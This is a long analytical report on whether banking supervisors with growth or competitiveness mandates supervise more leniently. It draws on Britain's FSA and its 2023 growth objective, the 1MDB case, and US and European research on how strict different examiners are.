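A more serious case involved 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund from which insiders stole billions of dollars. Some of the money passed through Singapore. MAS found lapses at one of the banks involved, BSI, in 2011 and serious ones in 2014, but did not close its Singapore business until 2016. It fined eight banks a total of S$29.1 million over the affair. In 2023 police uncovered a money-laundering ring and seized about S$3 billion in assets. In 2025 MAS fined nine institutions a further S$27.45 million.

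A supervisor that wants to attract wealth might well be slow to question where it came from, and the five years between the first findings at BSI and its closure are consistent with that. However, Swiss and other supervisors also missed parts of the 1MDB fraud, and MAS was eventually among the first to shut a bank over it. These cases show that a growth mandate need not lead to weak capital rules, but that a dual mandate may still do harm even when banks are sound.

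### Supervisors without the duty

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, had no legal duty to promote German finance. IKB, a lender to medium-sized firms, needed a rescue in 2007 after investing heavily in American mortgage debt. Hypo Real Estate, a much bigger property lender, needed one a year later, and the government later nationalised it. Turner thought American bank regulators, with their many examiners, had been no more successful than the FSA at preventing failures.

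Banks also failed in Britain when their supervisor had no legal duty to promote competitiveness. The Bank of England supervised British banks until 1998, and two banks collapsed in scandal under its supervision, BCCI in 1991 and Barings in 1995. But the Bank had long treated the City of London's success as part of its business, so this was not a clean test of supervision without a growth goal. Many comparisons have the same problem, because a finance ministry usually wants its banks to do well whether or not the law makes that a goal.

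Comparisons can also change with time. In 2009 Turner listed both Spain and Canada as countries whose banks had suffered less so far, and suggested that Spain's rules on setting aside money for future losses had helped. Three years later Spain had to borrow about €41 billion from the European rescue fund to support its banks. Canada's record has lasted longer, but with so few cases, one later failure can change the pattern.

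Growth duties therefore did not always lead to failure, and regulators without them failed too. The duties could still have made failure more likely, but the size of that effect can't be determined from a handful of countries that also differed in their housing markets, capital rules and politics.

### Would supervisors have been stricter without the duty?

According to the inquiries, the wording of the law played a small part. The FSA's report on RBS listed five circumstances that had shaped its approach: international capital rules had seemed sophisticated, experts around the world believed that financial innovation had made the system safer, Parliament had given the FSA a very wide range of work, outside reviewers had praised it as a model regulator, and politicians had kept up the pressure for a light touch that protected London's position. The list did not include the 2000 Act's requirement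 to consider competitiveness, although the FSA acknowledged that requirement elsewhere.

Turner mainly blamed the belief that markets correct themselves. He thought the worst failure was that nobody had acted on risks building up across the financial system. The government's 2010 paper came closest to blaming the duty to consider competitiveness, but it criticised "excessive concern" for competitiveness, which regulators can have without a legal duty.

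These accounts all came from people with something at stake. The FSA was explaining its own failure, and blaming ministers and worldwide opinion reduced its own share of the blame. Euromoney's *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself* complained that the FSA had in effect excused its staff for competently carrying out a "lousy regulatory system". The government that blamed light-touch regulation had just replaced the one that had demanded it. Ireland's central bank governor was investigating his own institution, though not his own decisions. Still, the ministers' speeches are public, so the evidence of political pressure does not depend on trusting the FSA.

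The FSA thought it almost certain that any proposal before the summer of 2007 to raise capital requirements or limit how fast banks could grow would have met extensive complaints about harm to London. Banks could have made those complaints even if Parliament had left the competitiveness clause out of the 2000 Act. The Act also required the FSA to consider whether the burdens it imposed were proportionate to their benefits, and a bank can easily present an argument about competitiveness as one about cost. Without the clause, ministers would still have given the same speeches and appointed the same kind of chairman.

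Without the duty to consider competitiveness, a worried official would have had a better reply, that London's market share was not the FSA's concern. But few officials were worried enough for this to matter. Members of the FSA's board told its investigators they had believed the risks to banks were manageable. Such a duty does most harm when officials see a danger but hesitate to act, and before 2007 the people running the FSA mostly did not see the danger. Repealing the duty in, say, 2004 would probably have changed little for RBS.

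The FSA's treatment of insurers supports this. Between 2002 and 2004 it made major changes to how it supervised them, which Turner credited with helping them withstand the crisis. The competitiveness duty covered insurers as well as banks, but the near-collapse in 2000 of Equitable Life, an old and respected insurer, had given the FSA a reason to be strict with insurers.

Consumer protection was the goal that most clearly took the FSA's attention from bank safety. Between January 2006 and July 2007, only one of the 61 major topics its board discussed related in any way to the soundness of banks. The same was true of only five of the 229 items reported to the board by the managing director responsible for the big banks. The board spent much of its time on mis-selling scandals and a campaign to make firms treat customers fairly, and many of the specialists were busy reviewing banks' risk models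 for the new international capital rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern, although the competing goal here was not growth.

After the crisis, the FSA assigned far more staff to bank safety. Its RBS team grew from six in August 2007 to 23 by the end of 2011, according to City A.M.'s *RBS REPORT*. The competitiveness duty remained in force throughout, so it evidently did not prevent strict supervision once ministers and the public wanted it. However, it might have made it easier to return to leniency later.

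Ireland offers better evidence that a promotion goal does harm. Officials there did see a danger in risky mortgages but hesitated, partly because they worried about Irish banks' market share. The law required them to put stability first, but nobody appears to have relied on that ranking when it mattered. A supervisor who obeyed the statute could have acted years earlier. The officials may have been responding more to ministers and bankers than to the promotion clause. Or they may have told themselves that a healthy industry and a stable one were the same thing, which would let a secondary objective influence a decision without anyone noticing a conflict.

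## What has Britain's growth objective changed since 2023?

Since August 2023, Britain's two main financial regulators have had to support economic growth as a secondary objective. They have since relaxed many rules, but ministers had planned several of these changes before the objective existed, and the biggest change on bank capital came from a committee that the objective doesn't cover. There has not yet been a severe downturn to test whether these changes have made British banks less safe.

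### What Parliament asked for

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* gave two regulators the objective of helping to make the British economy, particularly its financial sector, internationally competitive and supporting growth in the medium to long term. They are the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises around 1,500 banks, insurers and similar firms, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers. The Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of the PRA's approach* (2024) explains the limits Parliament placed on this objective.

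The PRA can pursue growth only while advancing its primary objectives, which are to keep firms safe and sound and to protect insurance policyholders. It must also act "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", such as the Basel Committee's minimum rules on bank capital, so it can't openly undercut other countries to attract business. This second limit is fairly loose, because the PRA has some say over which standards are relevant and can align with a standard without copying it exactly.

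The objective applies when the PRA makes rules or sets its general policies and procedures, but not when it decides about a particular firm. It can therefore affect the rules a British supervisor applies to a bank like the regional lender with the risky office loans, but it gives the supervisor no legal reason to be gentler because the region needs credit. Each year the regulators must also report on how their rules and guidance have advanced the objective.

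Parliament had repealed the earlier duty to consider competitiveness in 2012, but the PRA still had to consider the desirability of sustainable growth by law, and chancellors asked it in letters in 2021 and 2022 to consider competitiveness as well. After Britain left the European Union, its regulators took over writing many rules that EU institutions used to write. The Conservative government argued that regulators with so much new power should have to consider the economy, and the financial industry had wanted a competitiveness duty back for years.

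Campaigners such as the Transparency Task Force opposed the plan because they feared a return to the light-touch supervision of the 2000s. The House of Commons Treasury Committee supported a growth objective in 2022 but warned against weakening standards to attract business. The government had also planned to let ministers override the regulators' rules, but dropped the idea in November 2022 after critics, including Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, said it would damage the regulators' independence.

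### Training, metrics and a box on a form

The PRA's first response was mostly procedural. It held a conference, trained its policy staff, chose metrics to publish and added a box to its committee papers where authors explain how a proposal would affect competitiveness and growth. Its head at the time, Sam Woods, took on a personal performance objective to make the new goal part of the organisation's work.

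The Bank of England's Independent Evaluation Office published a review of these efforts in July 2024, based on about 90 interviews and a survey that 270 PRA staff answered. People outside the Bank had heard that the PRA's approach would change significantly but had not yet seen much difference in its behaviour. Some staff said that authors considered the objective only when writing the paper, after they had designed the policy. At that stage the objective seems to have worked much like a have-regard duty.

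More worryingly, the evaluators found that in the objective's first nine months, a considerable proportion of the supervision and authorisation staff they surveyed thought it applied to decisions about individual firms. The exclusion of those decisions protects safety only if supervisors know about it. Several supervisors also reported that firms had raised the objective with them. The evaluators recommended training supervisors on when not to act on the objective. They did not check whether any firm had received gentler treatment.

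For many of the metrics, the evaluators couldn't tell whether a higher or lower number would be better. The PRA's measures of speed are much clearer. For example, it aims to close 98 per cent of cases within the legal time limits. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an official with two tasks implies that staff will concentrate on what their managers can count, which here means processing applications quickly. That may do no harm in routine cases, and it helps new firms that would otherwise wait months for permission to compete.

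### The House of Lords asks for more

In June 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee published *Growing pains* (2025), the report of its first major inquiry. It found that the regulators' wariness of risk, uncertainty about the rules and inefficiency were holding back the growth objective, according to the law firm Linklaters' summary. The committee wanted regulators to change that culture and treat firms in a more tailored and proportionate way, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Lords committee report growing pains clarity and culture change required* (2025).

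Baroness Noakes, who later became the committee's chair, summarised the evidence in a March 2026 Lords debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)* (2026). Firms had complained of endless requests for information, slow authorisations and higher compliance costs than in other countries. The committee was also concerned that the PRA applies the full Basel rules to mid-sized banks, although those rules were written for international banks. Large banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models, but approval takes years and few mid-sized banks have it.

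This complaint is reasonable, since rules that favour the largest banks hold back competition and growth. But Northern Rock, which failed soon after it gained permission to use its own models, was also a mid-sized bank, so there is reason for caution.

Much of the committee's evidence came from the industry. Its first witness, Miles Celic, led the lobby group TheCityUK and said firms had warmly welcomed the committee's creation, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Noakes also told peers that some firms were too frightened to say in public what they told the committee in private. Firms that fear their regulators have probably not captured them, but the public can't check evidence given in private.

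The Treasury agreed with the committee's general aims but left several findings unanswered. It refused to review the metrics, although only two of them covered how finance supports the wider economy, and it rejected an independent comparison of regulatory costs across countries. A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response* (2025) reports that the committee repeated its requests in October 2025. The committee also asked for evidence that growth in the financial sector would produce growth elsewhere.

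In March 2026, Noakes said there were many initiatives but still no proof that they would make either the financial sector or the economy grow. The committee had been surprised to find no data on how much bank lending goes into productive investment. Positive Money, a campaign group, had just put the share at 6 per cent for the previous year. If that is roughly right, much of any extra lending under looser rules may go to uses such as mortgages on existing homes, which add little to economic output.

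### Which rules have changed, and which would have changed anyway?

The table lists the main changes that regulators or ministers have linked to growth or competitiveness.

| Change | Date | Decided by | Likely without the 2023 objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the cap on bankers' bonuses | October 2023 | PRA and FCA | Yes; ministers announced it in September 2022 |
| Looser rules for companies listing their shares in London | July 2024 | FCA | Probably; a government-commissioned review proposed many of them in 2021 |
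| Postponement of the Basel 3.1 capital rules from January 2025 to January 2027 | Three decisions, September 2023 to January 2025 | PRA, with the Treasury | Partly; the United States was late too |
| Withdrawal of a plan to name more firms under investigation | March 2025 | FCA | Unclear; the industry, ministers and peers had all attacked it |
| More room for lenders to offer mortgages above 4.5 times income | July 2025 | Financial Policy Committee | Yes; the objective doesn't cover this committee |
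| Less regulatory reporting, saving banks about £26 million a year | December 2025 | PRA | Partly; the Bank had been reviewing its data collection since 2020 |
| Lower benchmark for banks' Tier 1 capital, from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets | December 2025 | Financial Policy Committee | Yes; the objective doesn't cover this committee |
| Higher size threshold at which banks need extra funding to absorb losses, from £15–25 billion of assets to £25–40 billion | January 2026 | Bank of England | Yes; the decision is outside the PRA's functions |
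| Fewer checks on managers and staff, saving firms about £2 billion over ten years | Announced October 2026 | PRA and FCA | Partly; the Treasury began a review in March 2023 |

The Bank's evaluators reported that the PRA named the bonus cap as a case where the growth objective influenced its decisions. But the British government had opposed the cap since the EU introduced it, and the regulators had started work on abolishing it before Parliament passed the 2023 Act. The objective may have made the decision easier to defend without being the reason for it.

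Basel 3.1 is a better example of the objective at work. It is the last part of the international reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, and it limits how far banks can use their own models to lower their capital requirements. The PRA cited competitiveness and growth, as well as uncertainty about American plans, when it postponed the rules for the third time. A regulator without a growth goal might well have waited too, because British banks would have faced the rules before their American rivals, but it would have had to explain how the delay affected safety.

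The most important step on capital came from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks across the whole financial system. It cut its benchmark for banks' Tier 1 capital, the kind best able to absorb losses, from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Requirements for individual banks don't fall automatically with the benchmark, but if they fell by the same amount, a bank with risk-weighted assets of £1,000 million would need £130 million of Tier 1 capital instead of £140 million. It could use the £10 million difference to support about £77 million of new lending, or pay it out to shareholders. Either way, it would have less capital to absorb losses relative to its risk-weighted assets. The new benchmark is still above the Basel minimum, so a duty to align with international standards would not have prevented the cut.

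The Financial Policy Committee has had its own secondary objective since the reforms of 2012. It must support the government's economic policy, including its goals for growth and jobs, as long as this is consistent with financial stability. In his letter of 28 October 2026, in HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), Chancellor John Healey asked the committee to deliver its capital reforms "as quickly as possible" and said he expected further proposals.

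The latest changes weaken a safeguard introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, amid public anger that few bankers had been held accountable. Firms will no longer have to assess, certify and publicly register about 139,000 employees below senior management each year. They will also be able to appoint non-executive directors to senior roles by notifying the FCA instead of waiting for approval, according to Norman (2026), in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*. Regulators will still approve the most senior executives in advance.

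Most of these changes came after December 2024, when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote to 17 regulators about growth. The objective had already been in force for more than a year, and outsiders had seen little change in the PRA's behaviour. This suggests that pressure from ministers mattered more than the wording of the law, although the delay may also reflect the year or two that regulators need to consult on new rules. Ministers sometimes took credit for work already under way. After the letter, the government published 60 pledges from its key regulators. *Regulating for growth* (2026), by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that about half of them had been announced or were in place before the government's action plan of March 2025.

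### Who asks about growth, and who asks about safety?

Ministers have several regular ways to press financial regulators on growth. The Chancellor must write to them about the government's economic policy at least once in each Parliament, and they must reply every year. Lord Wilson told peers in the March debate that ministers review the regulators' performance twice a year and that the government has proposed stricter deadlines for authorising firms, according to Parallel Parliament. The Treasury also planned to update performance indicators for the key regulators every quarter.

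Callum Anderson, a Labour MP, opened a Commons debate in September 2026 by making what he called "a positive case" for the financial sector. He welcomed progress in getting the "overly cautious British saver" to invest (Hansard's *UK Financial Services* (2026)).

Regulators also face regular questions about safety. The Financial Policy Committee publishes two reports a year on threats to the financial system, and the Commons Treasury Committee questions its members about them. The International Monetary Fund examines the system about every five years. The law requires the regulators to investigate if they may have contributed to a serious failure, but only after the damage has happened. In the letter, Healey also asked for work on dangers from lenders outside the banking system and on the risks of AI.

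In *Why the new chancellor must rebalance growth and consumer protection*, Daley (2026) urged the new Chancellor, Healey, to let the FCA make full use of its Consumer Duty, a 2023 rule that firms must aim for good outcomes for their customers. Under the previous Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, the Treasury had pushed the other way, asking the FCA how it would deal with complaints about the duty from firms that mainly serve other businesses.

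So people can still argue for safety, but it has fewer targets and deadlines than growth. The people who ask regulators about growth also have more power over regulators' careers and duties than those who ask about safety. In January 2025 ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, the competition regulator, after complaining that it was not doing enough for growth. Reeves chose Katharine Braddick, who had spent four years as head of strategic policy at Barclays, one of Britain's largest banks, to run the PRA from July 2026. Braddick has named resilience, growth, innovation and transparency as her priorities for the next decade. She also said that regulation is rarely the deciding factor in growth, a more modest claim than ministers usually make.

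Officials have sometimes resisted pressure from ministers. In 2025 Reeves tried to arrange a meeting between banking supervisors and Revolut, a financial technology company seeking a full British banking licence. Bailey reportedly blocked it over concerns about political interference, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda*. Parliament kept decisions of this kind, about whether to license a single company, outside the growth objective. That limit held in this case because Bailey was willing to defend it and, as a governor with a fixed term, was hard for ministers to dismiss.

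Parliament may soon have less influence over financial regulators relative to ministers. A Financial Services and Markets Bill that was before the House of Lords in June 2026 would remove the requirement for the FCA and PRA to explain themselves to parliamentary committees. *Peers round on Labour for 'eliminating' financial watchdog oversight* (Norman, 2026) reports Noakes's objection that this would make her committee's work ineffective. Her committee had mostly pressed for more growth, so the change could reduce the total pressure on regulators, but more of that pressure would come from ministers in private.

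### The growth duty on other regulators

Outside finance, Britain has relied on a weaker duty. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many regulators to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. They should intervene only when necessary and in proportion to the problem. The duty took effect in March 2017, and in 2024 ministers extended it to the regulators of communications, energy and water. The FCA and PRA are exempt because they have their own growth objective.

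The growth duty covers many bodies whose main job is safety, including the Civil Aviation Authority, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the medicines regulator and the Health and Safety Executive, which inspects workplaces. Unlike the 2023 objective, it applies to inspection and enforcement as well as to rules. For example, a factory inspector must consider growth when deciding whether to issue a notice, but a bank supervisor doesn't have to when judging a bank's capital.

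The National Audit Office surveyed 56 regulators about the growth duty in 2025, and 71 per cent said they had done something differently because of it. Of the 40 regulators that described their changes, 60 per cent had discussed the duty at board level and 35 per cent had changed their decision-making criteria. Changing regulatory decisions was among the least common answers. The regulators were reporting on themselves and had an interest in showing ministers that they had responded.

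The growth duty had been poorly monitored. The Department for Business and Trade, which is responsible for the duty, gave auditors a list of 62 regulators it thought the duty covered, but ten of them said it did not apply to them. Only 18 sent reports when the department asked for them in 2024, and only four select committee hearings had ever mentioned the duty. The National Audit Office could not say whether the duty had increased growth, and it did not examine whether safety had suffered.

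In May 2026 the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill to strengthen the growth duty. The Bill would give leading regulators a "clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth without undermining their important core function", City AM reported. The government named the Health and Safety Executive as an example. Ministers would be able to issue formal instructions defining what growth means for each regulator. The Bill would also let regulators temporarily relax rules so that companies can test new products, including AI, according to *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill* (Figueiredo, 2026).

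The proposed wording leaves unclear how growth ranks against regulators' core functions. A mandate to "prioritise" growth sounds stronger than a secondary objective, but the condition about core functions makes it sound like one. The UK government's *Regulation action plan progress report July 2026* (2026) adds to the ambiguity by describing growth as something regulators will support "alongside" their core responsibilities. The final text will matter to an inspector deciding whether to close a factory for repairs or let it operate.

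The government exempted building safety rules from its plan to cut administrative costs, although following them costs business £1.1 billion to £1.7 billion a year in administration. It had already promised to review the guidance on those rules after the inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. This fits the earlier argument that safety gets the most protection while people still remember a disaster.

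### How much risk do ministers accept?

Many decisions involve a trade between a regulator's objectives, although the Bank's evaluators wrote that the PRA's objectives are not in tension because they are ranked. The ranking rules out such trades only in principle. The National Audit Office gives the example of mortgage rules. If regulators relax the checks on whether borrowers can afford their loans, more people can buy a home and more of them will later lose it. A regulator can call the number who lose their homes acceptably small and still say that its primary objective came first.

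The FCA has therefore repeatedly asked the government how much risk it will accept. Noakes's committee did not fully agree that ministers should answer for the regulator, but it wanted them to be more specific about risk. The government's 2025 strategy for financial services did not address the subject. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the Commons Public Accounts Committee made a similar request about regulators in general in June 2026. Ministers have said that regulation after the financial crisis went too far in trying to eliminate risk, but not how many more repossessions or failed firms would be too many.

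Ministers benefit politically from refusing to answer, because they can take credit for extra mortgages now and blame the regulator for repossessions later. Officials who expect this have a reason to stay cautious, so the refusal may be holding back the change the government wants. It also means that a later inquiry could not check whether the regulators had exceeded a limit set by ministers.

### What only a downturn will show

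British banks have stayed sound since 2023. In his letter, Healey credits regulators' work on resilience for how the sector came through recent shocks. But those were market shocks, and banks hold capital mainly for long recessions in which many borrowers lose their jobs and can't repay. Borrowers who took out larger mortgages after the 2025 changes have had little time to get into difficulty, and banks have barely begun to use their new leeway on capital.

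The bank failures of March 2023 can't be used to judge the objective either, because they happened five months before it took effect. The British arm of Silicon Valley Bank collapsed that month, and HSBC bought it for £1.

Researchers will also struggle to separate the objective's effects from those of other influences. Governments that supported it also wrote letters to regulators, chose their leaders and promised the industry lighter rules, and the Financial Policy Committee cut its capital benchmark under a different objective. Supervisors' judgments about individual banks are confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the staff who thought the growth objective applied to those judgments acted on that belief. The Bank could check by comparing its assessments of similar banks before and after August 2023.

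## Do supervisors with mixed incentives really go easier on firms?

They usually do. In most of the cases that economists have been able to study closely, supervisors with a stake in the local economy, or close ties to the banks they oversaw, were more lenient than a more distant supervisor was on the same facts. One result was later and more expensive bank failures. But strict supervision also reduced lending in a crisis, and almost none of this research tests a growth goal written into law.

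### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing the scores that two US bank supervisors give does not show which one is more lenient, because banks can choose their supervisor. A bank with a national charter, or licence, answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department, which shares supervision with either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Managers who expect trouble have a reason to choose whichever supervisor seems gentler.

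Suppose a strict supervisor rates every bank accurately on the CAMELS scale, where a higher number is worse, and a lenient one rates every bank half a point better than it deserves. If the strict supervisor oversees sound banks that deserve a 2, and the lenient one oversees weak banks that deserve a 3, their average ratings will be 2 and 2.5. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the lenient supervisor was the tougher one.

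Researchers therefore look for situations in which something other than the bank's condition, or its managers' preferences, determined who examined it.

### Two examiners for the same bank

The Riegle Act, a 1994 US law, let federal and state examiners take turns examining state-chartered banks, to spare the banks two examinations a year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare the scores that each kind of examiner gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

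Agarwal and colleagues found that the average bank's ratings got worse when federal examiners came and better when state examiners returned. This difference must come from the examiners, because a set schedule determines who comes next and federal examiners are no more likely than state ones to arrive in a bad year. If a bank were slowly getting worse, its ratings should worsen under both.

If the two groups had been equally strict, each would have made about half of the changes in the table.

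| Change in a bank's CAMELS rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The average gap was about a third of the typical variation in a single bank's score over time. It was widest for management, the component that leaves examiners the most room for judgement. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners. Some began to adjust their accounts in the six months before a federal visit, so the true gap in strictness may be larger than the gap in scores.

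The rotation covers only banks that scored 1 or 2 at their last examination, and most of them are small. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, told American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that the results held when they added banks rated 4 and 5. Federal examiners may also have marked banks down because they expected state examiners to mark them up again soon, which would exaggerate the difference between their ratings. The difference also doesn't show which examiners were right.

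### Which examiner was right?

Agarwal and colleagues found that in states where local examiners were most lenient compared with federal ones, more banks later failed, banks repaid less of the capital the government gave them in 2008, and the FDIC had to sell failed banks' assets at deeper discounts. These comparisons can't prove that leniency caused the damage, because a weak local economy could produce both.

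Their evidence on individual banks is better. The more harshly federal examiners had scored a bank relative to state examiners, the more likely it was to later become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5. A gap one standard deviation wider raised the likelihood by 40 per cent, so the federal examiners' harsher scores evidently reflected real weaknesses. Even so, the researchers concede that the best number of problem banks is not zero, since an economy needs some banks to take risks.

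Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the rotation to test cause and effect during the 2008 financial crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, some banks had just had a state examination and were due a federal one within 18 months, while others had just had their federal examination. The two groups looked alike beforehand. Examiners soon had more troubled banks than they could handle and concentrated on those they had already identified, so an early federal examination led to closer scrutiny for years.

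Among about 3,600 banks, those that had an early federal examination admitted to more losses and paid out less to shareholders. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail by the end of 2013, a large effect when only 3.4 per cent of the sample failed. Supervisors closed the failing ones more than a year sooner. Each closure cost the deposit insurance fund about 9 cents less per dollar of the bank's assets, compared with an average of 22 cents. The estimated saving is the least certain of these results because it rests on only 116 failures and is statistically weak.

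Agarwal and colleagues linked leniency to more bank failures, while Correia and colleagues found that strictness caused more. Both findings can be true because a bank failure in the United States is usually a supervisor's decision. Of 557 commercial banks that failed after 2000, all but 28 closed on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day. A lenient supervisor can therefore have fewer failures for a few years, which makes leniency look successful.

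### Why were state examiners gentler?

State examiners were more lenient than federal ones by a wider margin where the local economy was weaker. Agarwal and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in local unemployment widened the gap by about 50 per cent, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about 20 per cent. Unemployment had the largest effect of any explanation they tested. State officials apparently went easier on banks to protect local jobs and credit, and did so most when loans were going bad.

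This result comes closest of any in the research to showing what a growth goal might do. It resembles the case of the regional lender with risky office loans. A more charitable explanation is that local examiners know better which banks will recover. Later trouble at the banks where the two supervisors disagreed counts against that explanation, though the local examiners may still have been right in some cases.

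Some of the leniency came from a lack of training and experience, not from motives. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard, probably because their staff noticed more problems. Measures of state corruption explained little of the leniency. The prospect of jobs in finance didn't explain it either, since states whose examiners more often moved to such jobs were stricter.

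### Who pays the supervisor?

State banking departments get their income largely from fees on the banks they supervise, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve do not charge state banks for examinations. Fees usually rise with a bank's assets, so losing a large bank costs a department a large part of its income. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were about 30 per cent more lenient, relative to federal examiners, with banks one standard deviation larger. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so fees may not be the reason.

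Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, a working paper they later revised, found a way to isolate the effect of fees. A supervisor's fee schedule works like income tax, with a different rate for each band of assets. Suppose a bank pays $200 for each extra $1 million of assets up to $1 billion and $150 above that. As banks grow past $1 billion, their fees rise more slowly, but nothing else about them changes at that point. If the trend in how supervisors treat banks also changes there, the fees are the likely cause. Kisin and Manela concluded that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid more, and that those banks took advantage by taking more risk.

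Fee income can influence even a supervisor with no growth goal, because its budget depends on its banks staying in business and under its supervision. Fees can also lead supervisors to compete on price. The OCC, which relies on fees from national banks, cut its rates in the autumn of 2025 and kept them down for 2026, according to the trade publication Regulatory Report. Lower fees don't necessarily mean weaker supervision, but a supervisor that can lose banks to another supervisor has a reason to keep them content.

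### Countrywide, Washington Mutual and the supervisor they chose

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) took over supervising American savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, in 1989. It had no duty to promote home lending, but it depended almost entirely on fees from the thrifts it supervised.

In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift. The OCC had been examining its property appraisals more closely, and the Federal Reserve disliked its "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due each month. Agarwal and colleagues cite the move as an example of a bank picking a supervisor to suit its plans. Countrywide's loans soon went bad, and Bank of America bought it in 2008.

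Washington Mutual, a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the OTS's revenue. A Senate investigation found that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there from 2004 to 2008, yet kept its composite rating at 2 until February 2008. The FDIC, which would have to pay if the thrift failed, pressed for a 4 that summer. The OTS resisted until a week before the government seized Washington Mutual that September, in the largest bank failure in American history. The failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the thrift's assets.

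The OTS also bent its own standards for another thrift, IndyMac. In May 2008 one of its regional directors let IndyMac count $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the thrift officially "well capitalised". IndyMac failed in July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion.

These cases are weaker evidence against the OTS than they look, because it supervised firms that specialised in mortgages, and a housing crash would have hurt them under any supervisor. Citigroup, which the OCC and the Federal Reserve supervised, needed one of the largest rescues of the crisis. Agarwal and colleagues compared the scores that all the agencies gave, allowing for differences between banks and periods, and found that neither the OTS's nor the OCC's differed clearly from those of state examiners. They warn against reading much into this, because the OTS never rotated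 with another supervisor at the same thrifts.

Smaller banks seem to respond to leniency too. States whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones gained more new state banks, through new charters or relocation. The leniency may have drawn the banks in, or states that wanted more banks may have encouraged their examiners to be lenient.

### When Europe moved its largest banks to a new supervisor

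In November 2014 the European Central Bank took over supervising about 130 large banks in the euro area, while national authorities kept supervising the smaller ones. The rules stayed the same for both groups, but supervisors have a lot of discretion in applying them, particularly when they approve and monitor large banks' own risk models.

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied German firms that borrowed both from a bank that moved to the new supervisor and from one that did not. Any change in a firm's finances should have affected both banks' risk estimates alike. After the move, the risk weight on loans to the same firm rose by about 7 percentage points more at the banks under the European supervisor. If a bank must hold capital equal to 10.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, raising the weight on a €100 million loan from 50 to 57 per cent would increase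 the required capital from €5.25 million to about €6 million.

Before 2014, the large banks assigned risk weights 8.2 points lower than small banks did for the same firms, but the large banks then lost more on those loans. The German authorities had therefore let the large banks understate their risks, and the European supervisor ended this advantage.

The German pattern differs from the American one. Haselmann and colleagues found that national supervisors had favoured larger banks, but found no sign that they had favoured banks with heavy losses. This fits capture or close personal relations better than an effort to protect the economy in hard times. The German supervisor was lenient even though it had no duty to promote the industry.

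Under the European Central Bank, the stricter supervisor, large banks' models became worse at predicting which safer borrowers would default, while models under national supervisors improved. The ECB's distance from the banks reduced bias but probably also left it with less local knowledge.

### When the examiners left

A growth goal could also weaken supervision by taking staff and time away from it. A political quarrel over an office in the 1980s shows how thin supervision can become when examiners leave. The federal thrift supervisor moved its regional headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in 1983, and most of the supervision staff, 37 of 48 employees, quit rather than relocate, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. Only two of those who stayed were field agents, and they had to cover almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Washington did not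 send help until 1986, when 250 staff from other regions came for six weeks of examinations.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that thrifts in the region responded to the lack of oversight by making riskier loans, growing faster and relying more on low-quality capital. More of them failed, and the failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

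The region included Texas, where oil and property prices later collapsed, so a bad economy is the obvious alternative explanation. Manela (2018), discussing an early version of the study, noted that economic trouble can increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. Kandrac and Schlusche partly answer this in their draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018). They report that otherwise similar lenders in the area, which had a different supervisor that had not moved, showed none of these patterns.

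In Little Rock, the thrifts' supervisor had stopped visiting them, but it had not become friendlier to the industry. So the study is strong evidence that examinations restrain risk, and only indirect evidence about mixed incentives. The case is also extreme, since few growth mandates would leave a supervisor's office empty.

### Does strict supervision cost growth?

Supporters of growth mandates argue that strict supervisors hold back lending, and in a crisis they do. Correia and colleagues found that banks with an early federal examination lent less after 2008 in every category of loan. The cuts included business loans, which defaulted less often than other loans in the crisis, so the banks were not only turning away borrowers who couldn't repay. These banks also closed branches and employed fewer people. The researchers accept that some temporary forbearance may be worthwhile to sustain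 lending.

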